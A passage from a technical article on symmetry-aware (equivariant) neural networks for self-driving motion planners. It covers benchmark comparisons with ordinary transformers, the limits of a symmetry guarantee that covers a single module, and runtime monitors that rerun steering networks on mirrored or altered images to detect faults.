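The transformer with relative encodings scored no better than the one trained on rotated copies, 0.7251 against 0.7257. But to fit it into memory, Xu and colleagues limited each road user to information from eight others and four pieces of map. The equivariant model therefore had much less information, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of equivariance. Such a limit can also make the output depend on list order again when two neighbours are equally far away.

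In a further experiment on a small part of the validation data, limiting the map to four pieces lowered DriveGATr's score from 0.7617 to 0.7478. That loss is a little over a third of DriveGATr's lead over the transformer with relative encodings. The rest of the lead could come from the limit on road users or from other design differences. Removing the distance calculation lowered the score from 0.7478 to 0.7408.

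DriveGATr needs more memory and time than an ordinary transformer. With the same amount of context, it used 6.35 GB of memory during training, compared with the transformer's 3.28 GB, and took 58 milliseconds to simulate traffic, compared with 43. A model using relative encodings needed 15.19 GB and 82 milliseconds.

### Does built-in symmetry still pay with more data?

Xu and colleagues argue that the advantage of building the symmetry into a network's design would disappear only with far more data than any public driving dataset contains. They accept that the advantage shrinks as training grows, and a network with enough examples at every angle might learn the symmetry by itself. They cite earlier research in which equivariant models did better at every level of data or computation. They add that the best equivariant model for a given amount of computation is smaller, so it also runs faster.

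Large developers have much more data than the public datasets contain. The closest evidence here for data on that scale comes from Zoox's 33 million scenarios, where relative positions still helped. Most of the gain came from ignoring shifts in position, though, so the case for building in invariance to rotation is weaker.

*What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner* found that an equivariant network trained two to three times faster than an ordinary one but ended up hardly more accurate. Within the start-goal frame, the equivariant network reached 51.27 per cent and the ordinary one 51.12. The gap was wider when the networks also received the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, at 82.13 per cent against 79.37, so the paper's general conclusion that equivariance adds less than a point doesn't hold for every version it tested.

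The benefit of the frame itself also shrank with more data. With the obstacle information included, it fell from 22.4 points at 60 training layouts to 17.2 at 250. It is unknown where that decline would stop.

These results come from a simple robot in a cube and apply only partly to driving. The equivariant network handled the one rotation that the start-goal frame left free, but on a flat road the ego vehicle's frame leaves no rotation free. The study also didn't train an equivariant network on world coordinates, so it doesn't show whether such a network could replace the frame.

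For a driving planner, the frame is clearly the place to start. Built-in symmetry helps more when a model must predict many road users facing different ways or has limited training data. Faster training also helps a developer who retrains often. Even if a larger ordinary network matched an equivariant one in average accuracy, it could still fail at a rare heading.

### A guarantee for one module

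A proof covers only the part of the software it describes. Suppose a module f produces candidate paths that turn with the scene, and a module g then chooses a manoeuvre. In the turned scene, the system computes

g(f(Tx)) = g(T f(x))

which equals the original decision only if g also ignores the turn. PEP's published scoring formula fails this condition, even though its candidate paths turn correctly. Rules for choosing the nearest objects, a warning that compares raw headings, or a controller with a faulty angle conversion can undo the guarantee in the same way.

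The module's inputs can also be wrong. If a detector reports a parked car at the wrong angle, an equivariant planner will make the same mistake in every orientation. DriveGATr's guarantee covers only a flat plane, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that driving is a three-dimensional problem.

Built-in symmetry makes the module easier to check. The symmetry should hold before any training, so engineers can give the network random weights, rotate random inputs and compare the outputs. A difference larger than rounding error suggests a bug. The code for the robot study includes such tests, along with deliberately faulty cases that the tests should catch. The complete system still needs a paired test after the repair, on scenes that the engineers didn't use to find the fault.

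### Comparing transformed inputs while driving

A runtime monitor could catch some of the remaining faults on the road. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, built one for networks that steer from camera images. While the network drives, the monitor alters the current image and runs the network again. It then measures

u = |expected output − actual output|

Mirroring an image should reverse the sign of the steering angle. The other four changes, to brightness, contrast, noise and blur, should leave the angle about the same. The monitor combines u over the last ten images, giving recent ones more weight, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Ayerdi and colleagues set the threshold for their small rover 10 per cent above the highest value from seven normal laps.

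The mirrored-image check was the best of the five on the rover, which followed tape on a laboratory floor at up to 0.4 m/s. Ayerdi and colleagues also tested a steering network in a simulator. In both cases they ran the monitor on recordings, so its alarms never affected the driving. The table gives the share of recordings in which the mirrored-image check raised an alarm. For failures in the simulator, it instead gives the share of individual departures from the road that the check detected.

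| Situation | Rover, circuit 1 | Rover, circuit 2 | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network drives off the road | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Altered images or simulated weather cause a departure | 35% | 65% | 54% |
| Physical changes, such as an obstacle, cause a departure | 44% | 56% | Not tested |
| Normal driving | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Faulty network stays on the road | 53% | 23% | Not tested |

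The monitor was good at detecting faulty networks on the rover, and requiring the alarm four seconds before the departure hardly changed the results. The monitor was much less reliable when the surroundings caused the problem. It also often raised an alarm for networks that had faults but completed the lap. An engineer might want to know about those faults, but a vehicle that braked at every such alarm would be hard to use.

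None of the five checks rotates a scene or renames anything. For a planner that works from object lists, a monitor could run an open-loop rotation test on each plan as the vehicle drives. It could also shuffle the vehicle list or, for a language model, the answer options. These checks would work better at junctions than mirroring, because mirroring can change who has priority.

A planner with memory needs a separate history for the transformed scene, as Ayerdi and colleagues point out for networks that remember earlier images. Otherwise the second run would mix two orientations. The monitor also needs a threshold above the planner's noise floor. At ten plans a second, false alarms on 0.1 per cent of plans would mean 36 an hour, so it makes sense to require several disagreements in a row unless one of the plans is immediately dangerous.

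When the two decisions differ, comparing them doesn't show which is right. At the two-car crossing, "yield" is the cautious response. On a fast road with traffic close behind, sudden braking could be the more dangerous option, so engineers have to choose a response for each type of situation in advance. If the planner wrongly proceeds in every orientation, the two runs will agree and the monitor will raise no alarm.
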